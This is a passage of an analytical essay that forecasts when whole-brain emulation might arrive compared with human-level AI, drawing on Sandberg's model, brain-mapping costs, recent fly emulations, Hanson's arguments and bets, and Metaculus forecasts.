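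The exponential version gives the latest date because a single exponential fitted to the whole record misses the faster growth after 2000. The choice of curve moves the median by half a century, although Sandberg writes that the alternatives "do not change the conclusions drastically". He warns that the model mostly combines his own guesses. Its budget also never grows, which is an odd assumption for a technology that might take until 2100.

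Hardware was the last component to arrive in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Earlier scanning would therefore have made no difference in more than 90% of runs. This result assumes that better scans don't speed up neuroscience, though Sandberg suggests they probably would.

In 2014, Sandberg centred the computing requirement near $10^{22}$ FLOP per second, a thousand times the 2025 estimate, so hardware should now less often be the last requirement met. Industrial-scale work on scanning whole human brains still has not begun. If it begins at a random time between 2027 and 2044, the average start is around 2035 instead of 2029. Scanning would then be ready in about 2047 on average, and neuroscience would also start later.

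### The shortage of data

Computers can already run a model with as many neurons as a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom describe one from 2005 with $10^{11}$ neurons, which took 50 days to calculate one second of activity. To save memory, the program generated connections as it needed them, so they were not the connections of any real brain. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* reports that in 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised a computer simulation of a human brain within ten years. An emulation needs data about a real brain as well as enough neurons, and those data exist only for very small brains.

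| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume (mm³) | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | 0.002 (whole body) | Complete, several times | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | 0.08 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 0.04 | Complete in both sexes | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | 420–460 | 1 mm³ | About 1 million |
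| Human | 86 billion | 1–1.5 million | 1 mm³, mostly not proofread | Tiny samples in patients |

Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while distinguishing single cells. The usual method makes neurons glow when they are active and images them 1 to 30 times a second, too slowly to catch many individual signals. Recordings last minutes or hours, and researchers often have to hold the animal's head still.

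The worm *C. elegans* shows why a wiring map is not enough to emulate a brain. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons quotes sceptics who complain that we have had the worm's map since 1986 and still have no convincing digital worm. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that helps to explain this. Researchers activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, measuring how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often did not follow the routes the map predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses.

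Current models of the worm can crawl in a realistic zigzag, and neural networks trained on recordings can predict its brain activity about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the lack of better models to missing measurements. The tools for activating worm neurons with light date only from 2005, and methods for tracking neurons in a moving worm came later. Their explanation is reasonable, but it also means that having a complete map of the smallest brain in the table for forty years was not enough to produce a better model.

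*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short summary of the report, estimates that the brains of animals with under a million neurons could be emulated "within the decade", at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. These are the only brains in which researchers can hope to measure wiring and activity almost completely, preferably in the same individual, and find out which details a model can leave out.

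A mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fly and a brain 10,000 times larger. A human has around a million times as many neurons as a fly and a brain 30 million times larger. Wiring can still be mapped at this scale because preserved tissue lasts long enough for microscopes to image it. Neural activity, however, has to be recorded in a living animal, and light does not reach far into a large brain. Measured by neurons and sampling rate together, recording has improved about a hundredfold since 2008. At that pace, it would take 16 more years to get from recording a million mouse neurons to recording all 70 million, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to hinder progress.

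The proposal for mammals is therefore to predict what neurons do from their shape, connections and molecules, using rules learned in small animals. Emulating a human brain depends on whether those rules carry over to humans, which nobody can test until the rules work in a small brain.

### The cost of a wiring map

The cost of reconstructing and checking one neuron has fallen from about \$16,500 for the first worm map to about \$100 in recent zebrafish work. At \$100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost \$7 billion and a human brain \$8.6 trillion. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that proofreading a mouse brain would cost \$7–21 billion and imaging it only \$200–300 million.

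Mapping a human brain for \$1 billion would require cutting the cost per neuron by another factor of 8,600, to about one cent. The cost has fallen by a factor of 165 in roughly forty years. At that rate, the remaining fall would take about 70 years, but if costs start to fall tenfold every five years, it would take 20.

The faster rate is plausible because automatic tracing has recently improved a great deal. Zanichelli and colleagues report that new methods have cut important errors at least tenfold and reduced the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging. If the methods worked as well on a whole mouse brain, the map would cost around \$500 million instead of many billions. So far the team claims these gains only for pieces of about a cubic millimetre.

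Brain mapping still relies heavily on human labour. 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the newest fly map took ten years and 44 person-years of manual proofreading. The map contains 166,700 neurons, so proofreading took about half an hour per neuron. At the same rate, a mouse would take 18,000 person-years and a human 23 million, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

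Even if proofreading cost nothing, imaging would still be expensive. The Wellcome estimate for a mouse brain assumes 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. A human brain has roughly 2,800 times the volume, so scanning one in five years would take 56,000 such microscopes and cost well over \$500 billion. Many researchers are therefore hopeful about expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until cheaper light microscopes can resolve its synapses. It can also show which proteins are present, which provides some of the information that electron microscopes miss.

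### The virtual flies of 2026

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulation of a complete fruit fly brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a simulated body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model came from a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues. The connection to the body was new, but Eon had not released it, so outsiders could not check how much of the body's behaviour came from the brain model. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Shiu holds shares in Eon and co-wrote the 2025 report.

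Many more virtual flies appeared in September, after researchers at Janelia, Cambridge and Google published a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system. The map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so it covers the full path from the senses to the muscles. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that programmers soon had the model running the games Doom and Super Mario 64. A graduate student put it into Minecraft within two days with the help of GPT-6 Astra. 新智元 concluded from this that whole-brain emulation was becoming possible as a personal project.

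The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault disagreed, writing in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "We have not uploaded flies." Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not include a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of one, in which a fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, said the model was overtrained on a single song, did not work on others, and made little use of what the fly saw. Almost any network could memorize one song, so the performance is no evidence that the model works like a fly's brain.

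The demonstrations do show that a student can now run a model the size of a fly's brain. That was never the main difficulty, since Sandberg and Bostrom thought in 2008 that computers were already fast enough for insect brains. The map is a much greater advance, because modellers no longer have to guess how a fly's brain connects to its body.

### Decades behind AI, or closer

One reason to expect brain emulation to come decades after human-level AI is that researchers will want proof that the method works in a fly, and then in a mouse, before they destroy a human brain to copy it. If a scan missed an important molecule, they could not repeat it on the same brain. The field is also tiny; Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation.

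Learning is also hard to emulate because synapses change over hours and days. An electron microscope can image a brain only once, and recordings are too short to capture much of this change. The website's minimum standard for an emulation requires nearly all the neurons, an accurate wiring map, varied cell types and realistic timing, but not the ability to learn, so a fly model could meet it and be unable to form a memory. A human emulation with the same limitation might hold a short conversation but could not learn a job, so it would not be human-level AI in any useful sense.

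More hopeful researchers point to how quickly the tools are improving. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation where one of the report's authors works, estimated that full emulations of a zebrafish and a fruit fly were three to eight years away. For a human brain it estimated "a few decades", which is close to Sandberg's median and later than most forecasts for AI. The two sides therefore disagree less about the human brain than about the fly. Eon's plan to emulate a mouse by 2028 is the outlier, since that is before the Allen Institute's earliest date for a fly.

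More money could bring human brain emulation sooner, but it would help some steps more than others. Sandberg and Bostrom expected extra funding to speed up scanning and computing fairly easily, but to do less for neuroscience. AI would probably also help unevenly. It can already trace neurons and write simulation code, but it cannot make tissue absorb chemicals or animals age any faster. If very capable AI arrives in the 2030s, emulation will probably come sooner than past trends suggest, though still after the AI.

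### Milestones to watch

Eon's deadline comes first, in early 2028. A model with 70 million neurons would not be enough to meet it without a map of how the neurons in a mouse brain are connected. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, and current projects aim to map only 2–3% of one. If Eon announces a mouse brain emulation without a complete map, the connections in the emulation will be largely guesswork.

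We will learn more from whether the Allen Institute's estimate of 2029 to 2034 proves right. An emulation would need to pass a harder test than playing a game, such as predicting how the animal responds when researchers silence neurons that the modellers never saw silenced. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest another test, training an animal before scanning it and checking whether the emulation still has the trained response. If a fly emulation passed both tests by 2030, the forecast of 2064 for humans would begin to look late. If no fly or zebrafish emulation had passed even the first by 2035, neuroscience would be what limits progress, and dates before the middle of the century would be hard to defend.

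Two measures to follow in the meantime are the largest share of any brain that researchers have recorded cell by cell and the cost per neuron in mammals. The share recorded has yet to reach 90%. At \$10 per neuron, a large research programme could afford a mouse brain, but a human brain would still cost \$860 billion.

Based on computing alone, Sandberg and Bostrom expected a mouse emulation 11 to 19 years before a human one. If a human emulation arrived in 2064, the mouse emulation would arrive between 2045 and 2053. But that interval assumes that hardware is the last requirement to be met. If neuroscience is last, computers and scanners may already be good enough when researchers find the missing rules, and a human emulation could follow the first mouse emulation as soon as somebody paid for the scan.

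## How several routes change the expected date

People who want to know when machines will do human intellectual work may not care whether engineers designed those machines or copied a brain. Their forecast has to cover both routes and use the earlier arrival date, so adding a route can only bring the forecast forward. Emulation itself can't arrive until the last of its requirements is met, which means any extra requirement can only delay it.

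Let $P_1$ be the chance that AI built without copying a brain reaches human level by a given year, and $P_2$ the chance that emulation does. If the two are independent, the chance that neither arrives is $(1-P_1)(1-P_2)$, so the chance that at least one arrives is

$$P = 1-(1-P_1)(1-P_2).$$

If AI has a 40% chance by 2050 and emulation has a 10% chance, the combined chance is 46%. Adding the two gives 50%, which is too high because it double-counts the cases in which both arrive.

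### Slow AI and fast AI

Suppose that each route has a constant yearly chance of success, with a median wait of $m_1$ years for AI and $m_2$ years for emulation. The combined median is then

$$M = \frac{m_1m_2}{m_1+m_2},$$

and the chance that emulation comes first is $m_1/(m_1+m_2)$.

Someone who agrees with Hanson that AI is centuries away might choose a median of 300 years for AI and 100 for emulation. The combined median is then 75 years, with a 75% chance that emulation comes first. Someone who trusts recent trends in AI might choose 10 years for AI and 50 for emulation. The combined median is then about 8 years, with a 17% chance that emulation comes first. Including emulation shortens the first forecaster's median by 225 years and the second's by only 20 months.

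A constant yearly chance is a poor model for emulation. With a median of 50 years, it implies a 1.4% chance of a human brain being emulated next year, although nobody has yet mapped a mouse brain. In the main version of his 2014 model, Sandberg gave emulation an even chance by 2064 but only a 2.4% chance before 2040. A constant yearly chance with the same median would have given 30% before 2040.

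We can roughly correct for this by assuming that emulation is impossible for 20 years and then has a constant yearly chance, chosen to keep the same median.

| AI median | Emulation median | Emulation's yearly chance | Combined median | Emulation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 years | 100 years | Constant | 75 years | 75% |
| 300 years | 100 years | Zero for 20 years, then constant | 79 years | 75% |
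| 10 years | 50 years | Constant | 8 years | 17% |
| 10 years | 50 years | Zero for 20 years, then constant | 10 years | 6% |

The correction hardly matters if AI is slow. If AI is fast, emulation no longer affects the median, because AI has a 75% chance of arriving before emulation becomes possible.

### Hanson's case for emulation

Hanson expects emulation to come before AI partly because his estimate for AI is long. He gives another reason in a post announcing a bet on the subject. Bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes contain a great deal of detail that has adapted to other detail, and replacing such a system from scratch takes so much work that people usually modify the old one or find a way to carry most of it over. The human mind is one of the most intricate systems of this kind, and the world economy has adapted to human minds. An emulation would keep all that detail, while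 the designers of a new mind would have to reinvent it.

Hanson also expects emulations to remain useful as AI improves. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he points out that computers have been gaining on people partly because their hardware keeps improving while brains stay the same. Emulations ("ems") would run on the same hardware as AI, so AI would not have that advantage over them. He adds that old technologies often survive beside new ones when the work is varied. Builders still use wood even though they have steel, and people with cars still walk. Mental work is very varied, so he thinks emulations could keep many jobs for a long time.

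In *The Age of Em*, Hanson gave the book at least a 5% chance of being a useful guide to the future. This reasoning raised his estimate to 80%. But most of the reasoning concerns what happens once emulations exist, so it gives little support to the claim that they will exist before human-level AI. He also has to assume that no team will find a few key insights that let it build a generally capable AI quickly, and he considers such a discovery very unlikely.

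### Ten doublings in ten months

Hanson forecasts that emulations would make the economy double every month, and he bases this on earlier changes in growth. In a talk about his book *The Age of Em*, he says that the economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years since industry. Growth became 250 times faster at the first transition and 67 times faster at the second. Another jump within that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Two transitions are very little evidence for a pattern, and the pattern does not show that emulation would cause the next one, since human-level AI could cause it too.

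In Hanson's example, AI is still ten economic doublings away when emulations arrive. With the economy then doubling every month, 150 years of AI progress would take ten months. He also explains on Overcoming Bias why the wait could be shorter or longer. AI would need only five doublings if researchers learned so much from inspecting emulated brains that AI advanced twice as fast as other technology, and twenty if half the economy's growth came from making more emulations instead of from innovation. Under these assumptions, AI would arrive five to twenty months after the first emulations.

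Some people expect a much shorter wait. They imagine a million excellent researchers, emulated at a million times human speed, finishing three centuries of AI research in a tenth of a second. Hanson replies that these emulations would cost at least as much to run as a trillion at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford them. He also thinks most useful innovation comes from outside formal research.

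A writer at Econlib (2016) objected that the world economy will never double in a year, much less in a month. A reader, Elias Hakansson, answered that emulations need only computers, electricity and buildings with a network connection, and that a monthly doubling of these seems reasonable. For comparison, a 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, uses a forecast that the world's stock of AI chips will grow from the equivalent of 18 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025 to 40 million at the end of 2026, which is a doubling in about ten months. Chipmakers can grow this fast partly by drawing money, power and workers from a much larger economy. An emulation economy that already made up most of the world economy could not do that, and it would have to grow ten times faster.

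### Why AI might come first anyway

Engineers can often replace a biological system without copying its details. Aircraft fly without feathers or flapping wings, and much of what a neuron does keeps the cell alive rather than helping the brain think. Hanson's examples also differ from AI because replacing a city or a legal code disrupts everyone who depends on it, whereas a company can start using AI for a few tasks while people continue to do the rest.

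Language models are a more serious problem for Hanson's argument, because he compares copying a mind with designing one from scratch, and developers of language models do neither. They train a general algorithm on a huge amount of human writing, which gives the model much of what people know without anyone scanning a brain. These models also fit fairly easily into an economy adapted to human minds, since people can instruct them in ordinary language. Hanson may therefore be right that reusing the detail already in human minds is a great advantage, but wrong that brain emulation would be the first technology to do it.

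In *Lena, or the road not taken*, Belkin compares how AI developed with a short story in which digitised human brains do paid work such as driving and translation. He writes that a sensible futurist of 25 years ago would have bet against both AI and brain uploading within a lifetime. Since then, machine learning rather than brain measurement has led to digital intelligence.

Emulation research could even lead to human-level AI sooner, before anyone has emulated a brain. If neuroscientists discovered how synapses change during learning, AI developers could use the rule as soon as somebody published it, without a map of anyone's brain.

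Estimates of this effect are small. The 2026 memo calculates that spending \$100 million on emulation before AGI would make AGI arrive about a day earlier. Hanson compares studying brain circuits to reading another programmer's tangled code, and doubts that it would even double the pace of AI progress. Both estimates are guesses, and the effect would be larger if AI lacks one important idea that researchers could learn from brains. But that possibility is an odd argument for emulation coming first, since it would make AI come sooner.

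### The bets

Hanson has made at least two bets on emulation. In the first, with Joshua Fox, the loser pays the value, when the bet is settled, of \$3,000 invested in funds like the S&P 500 when the bet was made. The odds are even, so Hanson needs a better than 50% chance of winning to expect a profit.

The bet ends when human-level or better machine intelligence routinely controls more computing power than ordinary human brains do. Hanson wins if emulation-based systems control most of the machines' share. The bettors will classify a doubtful system by asking whether it is closer to an emulation of the cell connections in a particular brain or to the general algorithms that appear in AI journals. They agreed to cancel the bet if its terms no longer make much sense.

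These terms depend on which technology dominates, so a bet on AI could lose even if AI arrives first. An H100 performs about $10^{15}$ low-precision operations per second, near the middle of the range that Carlsmith estimated for a brain. If each chip counts as one brain, matching humanity would take about eight billion chips, 200 times the stock forecast for the end of 2026. At the growth rate in that forecast, the stock would reach that number about six years later. The comparison is rough, because the bet counts the operations of individual logic gates. But it suggests that the bet could stay open for years after human-level AI arrives, which would give emulations time to catch up. Inefficient emulations would also help Hanson, since an emulation that needs 20,000 chips would control the computing power of all of them.

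Robin Hanson's other opponent is Matthew Barnett, who also offered the bet on slow AI progress. Barnett asked Metaculus users whether emulations would come before AGI that does not copy a brain, in a question titled *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. In October 2024, 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning.

Other forecasts on the site are lower still. In October 2025, 434 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) gave emulation a 1% chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence. In November, a page created by Aldred (2024) showed the same 1% for mind uploading before AGI. These forecasts are not really separate evidence, because they come from users of one website who have probably read the same arguments. The question about the first route also doesn't close until 2060, so a careless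 answer may not lower a forecaster's score for decades. Still, these weaknesses can't explain a gap as large as the one between the 1–3% forecasts and the even odds Hanson accepted on a closely related claim.

### When one route affects the other

The formula for combining routes assumes that news about one tells us nothing about the other. That is clearly false here, since very capable AI would help to build emulations. The 2026 memo estimates how long a human emulation would take if AGI arrived tomorrow:

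| Step | Months |
|---|---|
| Finding the rules by which neurons work and change | 3–12 |
| Scanning, emulating and checking at least one mouse | 2–4 |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 |

The steps mostly have to happen in sequence. According to the memo, they would take about six months in total if nearly everything works the first time, but more realistically over a year. Even with AI's help, cultured neurons need one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them, and preparing the tissue of a whole human brain takes weeks.

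An early emulation is therefore likely to be one that AI helped to build. Metaculus forecasts seem to reflect this. In October 2025, Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full* (2019) gave a median of November 2073. The site also showed a range that started in January 2042. If this range covers the middle half of the probability, as it does for the site's AGI question, emulation had a 25% chance of arriving by 2042. The AGI forecast from the same month left about a 32% chance that general AI would not have arrived by then. If the two were independent, the chance that emulation would come first would be at least

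$$0.25 \times 0.32 = 8\%.$$

The direct forecast was 1%. The two questions had different respondents and definitions, but the simplest explanation is that forecasters expect emulation by 2042 mainly if AI has already arrived. Entering the full 25% for emulation in the formula will exaggerate how much the second route adds.

Events that delay both routes have a similar effect. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a war or a long depression prevents both until after 2060. Otherwise, AI has a 75% chance by then and emulation has 40%, independently. Overall, AI's chance is 60% and emulation's is 32%, and the formula combines these into 73%. The true figure is

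$$0.8 \times (1 - 0.25 \times 0.6) = 68\%.$$

Emulation raises the total by 8 points instead of 13 because it adds nothing when the same event has stopped both routes. The several-century pause in innovation that Hanson discusses on The Cognitive Revolution would be an extreme example of such an event. Even if a forecaster doesn't know how the routes are related, the chance that at least one succeeds is no smaller than the larger of their separate chances and no larger than their sum.

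A ban on further AI development would make emulation more important. The ban would delay AI while leaving time for brain research, though researchers would have to manage without better AI. According to the memo, this is the only situation in which emulations could do much to make the arrival of AI safer. The memo gives a 10% chance that they would be useful for this and, if so, a 10% chance that governments could sustain a worldwide ban, for a combined chance of 1%. The chance that matters for the arrival date is larger, because emulation could still be the first route to succeed after a ban even if it did nothing for safety.

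### Simulated evolution and biological enhancement

Nick Bostrom discusses further routes in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. One is to simulate evolution and let selection find an intelligent design. He estimated that running the simulation in one year would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations per second, and concluded that computers would not be fast enough even after another century of Moore's law.

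Cotra's evolution anchor, $10^{41}$ FLOP in total, lies within his range. If physical computing keeps growing 3.6x a year, the rate Epoch measured, a training run would reach it in about 2052. But if the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, spending would have to grow about a hundred-billion-fold by then, which is impossible. The earlier dates based on effective compute don't apply either, because they include gains from better algorithms, which come largely from avoiding the kind of blind search that evolution performs. By the time anyone could afford to repeat evolution, developers would have had vastly more computing than today for every other method. Simulated evolution therefore adds almost nothing to the chance of an early arrival.

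Biological enhancement would produce more capable people, not human-level machines, so it can affect a forecast of human-level AI only by providing better researchers to speed up the other routes. Bostrom considers it because his subject is intelligence beyond the human level, however it is reached. He estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos could raise IQ by at most about 12 points. Karavani and colleagues found in 2019 that, with the genetic predictors of the time, the top-scoring embryo would average only about 2.5 points above the others. Predictors may have improved since, but children still take about 25 years to become researchers. If the median time to human-level AI is ten years and the yearly chance is constant, there is only an 18% chance that it will take longer than 25 years.

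### Whether an emulation would count

In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson treats emulations as a standard route to human-level AI. That is reasonable if "human-level AI" means a machine with a person's abilities. But many definitions require more than any one person can do, and some include a limit on cost.

| Definition | Would an emulation of one educated adult qualify? |
|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: the mental abilities of a well-educated adult | Yes, if it can form lasting memories; otherwise it scores at most 90% |
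| Metaculus, general AI | Probably not; it should pass the Turing test, but few people would average 90% on such a broad set of exams |
| Davidson: virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost | No; the best specialists would beat it |
| Forecasting Research Institute: better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost | No |
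| AI Impacts, HLMI: every task better and more cheaply than human workers | No |

Copying many specialists would solve part of the problem, since together the emulations could cover most occupations, but they would still have to be cheap enough. The 2026 memo estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 H100s, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory, and would cost \$40,000 an hour. It might run at one to five times human speed, so an hour of its work would cost between \$8,000 and \$40,000, or 40 to 200 times the pay of a senior professional. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a similar median of \$7,620 for an hour of an emulation's experience, but their range was \$138 to \$381,000.

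The later emulation arrives, the less its cost matters. If hardware gets ten times cheaper every 6.4 years, as ordinary computers did in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, an emulation built at today's prices would take 10 to 15 years to become as cheap as hiring a professional. One built in 2064 would cost about five cents an hour from the start.

Even a late emulation could be expensive, however, if it needed more computing than the memo assumes. In more than half of Sandberg's runs, hardware was the last requirement to arrive, and the first emulation needed between \$1 million and \$1 billion worth of computers. He considers about \$1 million the level at which emulations start to compete with people. In most of those runs, the first emulation would match a person's ability but cost too much to count as HLMI. If neuroscience arrived last, computers might already be cheap enough to run thousands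 of emulations, and HLMI could follow almost at once. Sandberg's 2064 is a date for the first emulation, while the AI Impacts date is for HLMI, so a forecaster should add the time emulations would need to become cheaper than workers before combining the two.
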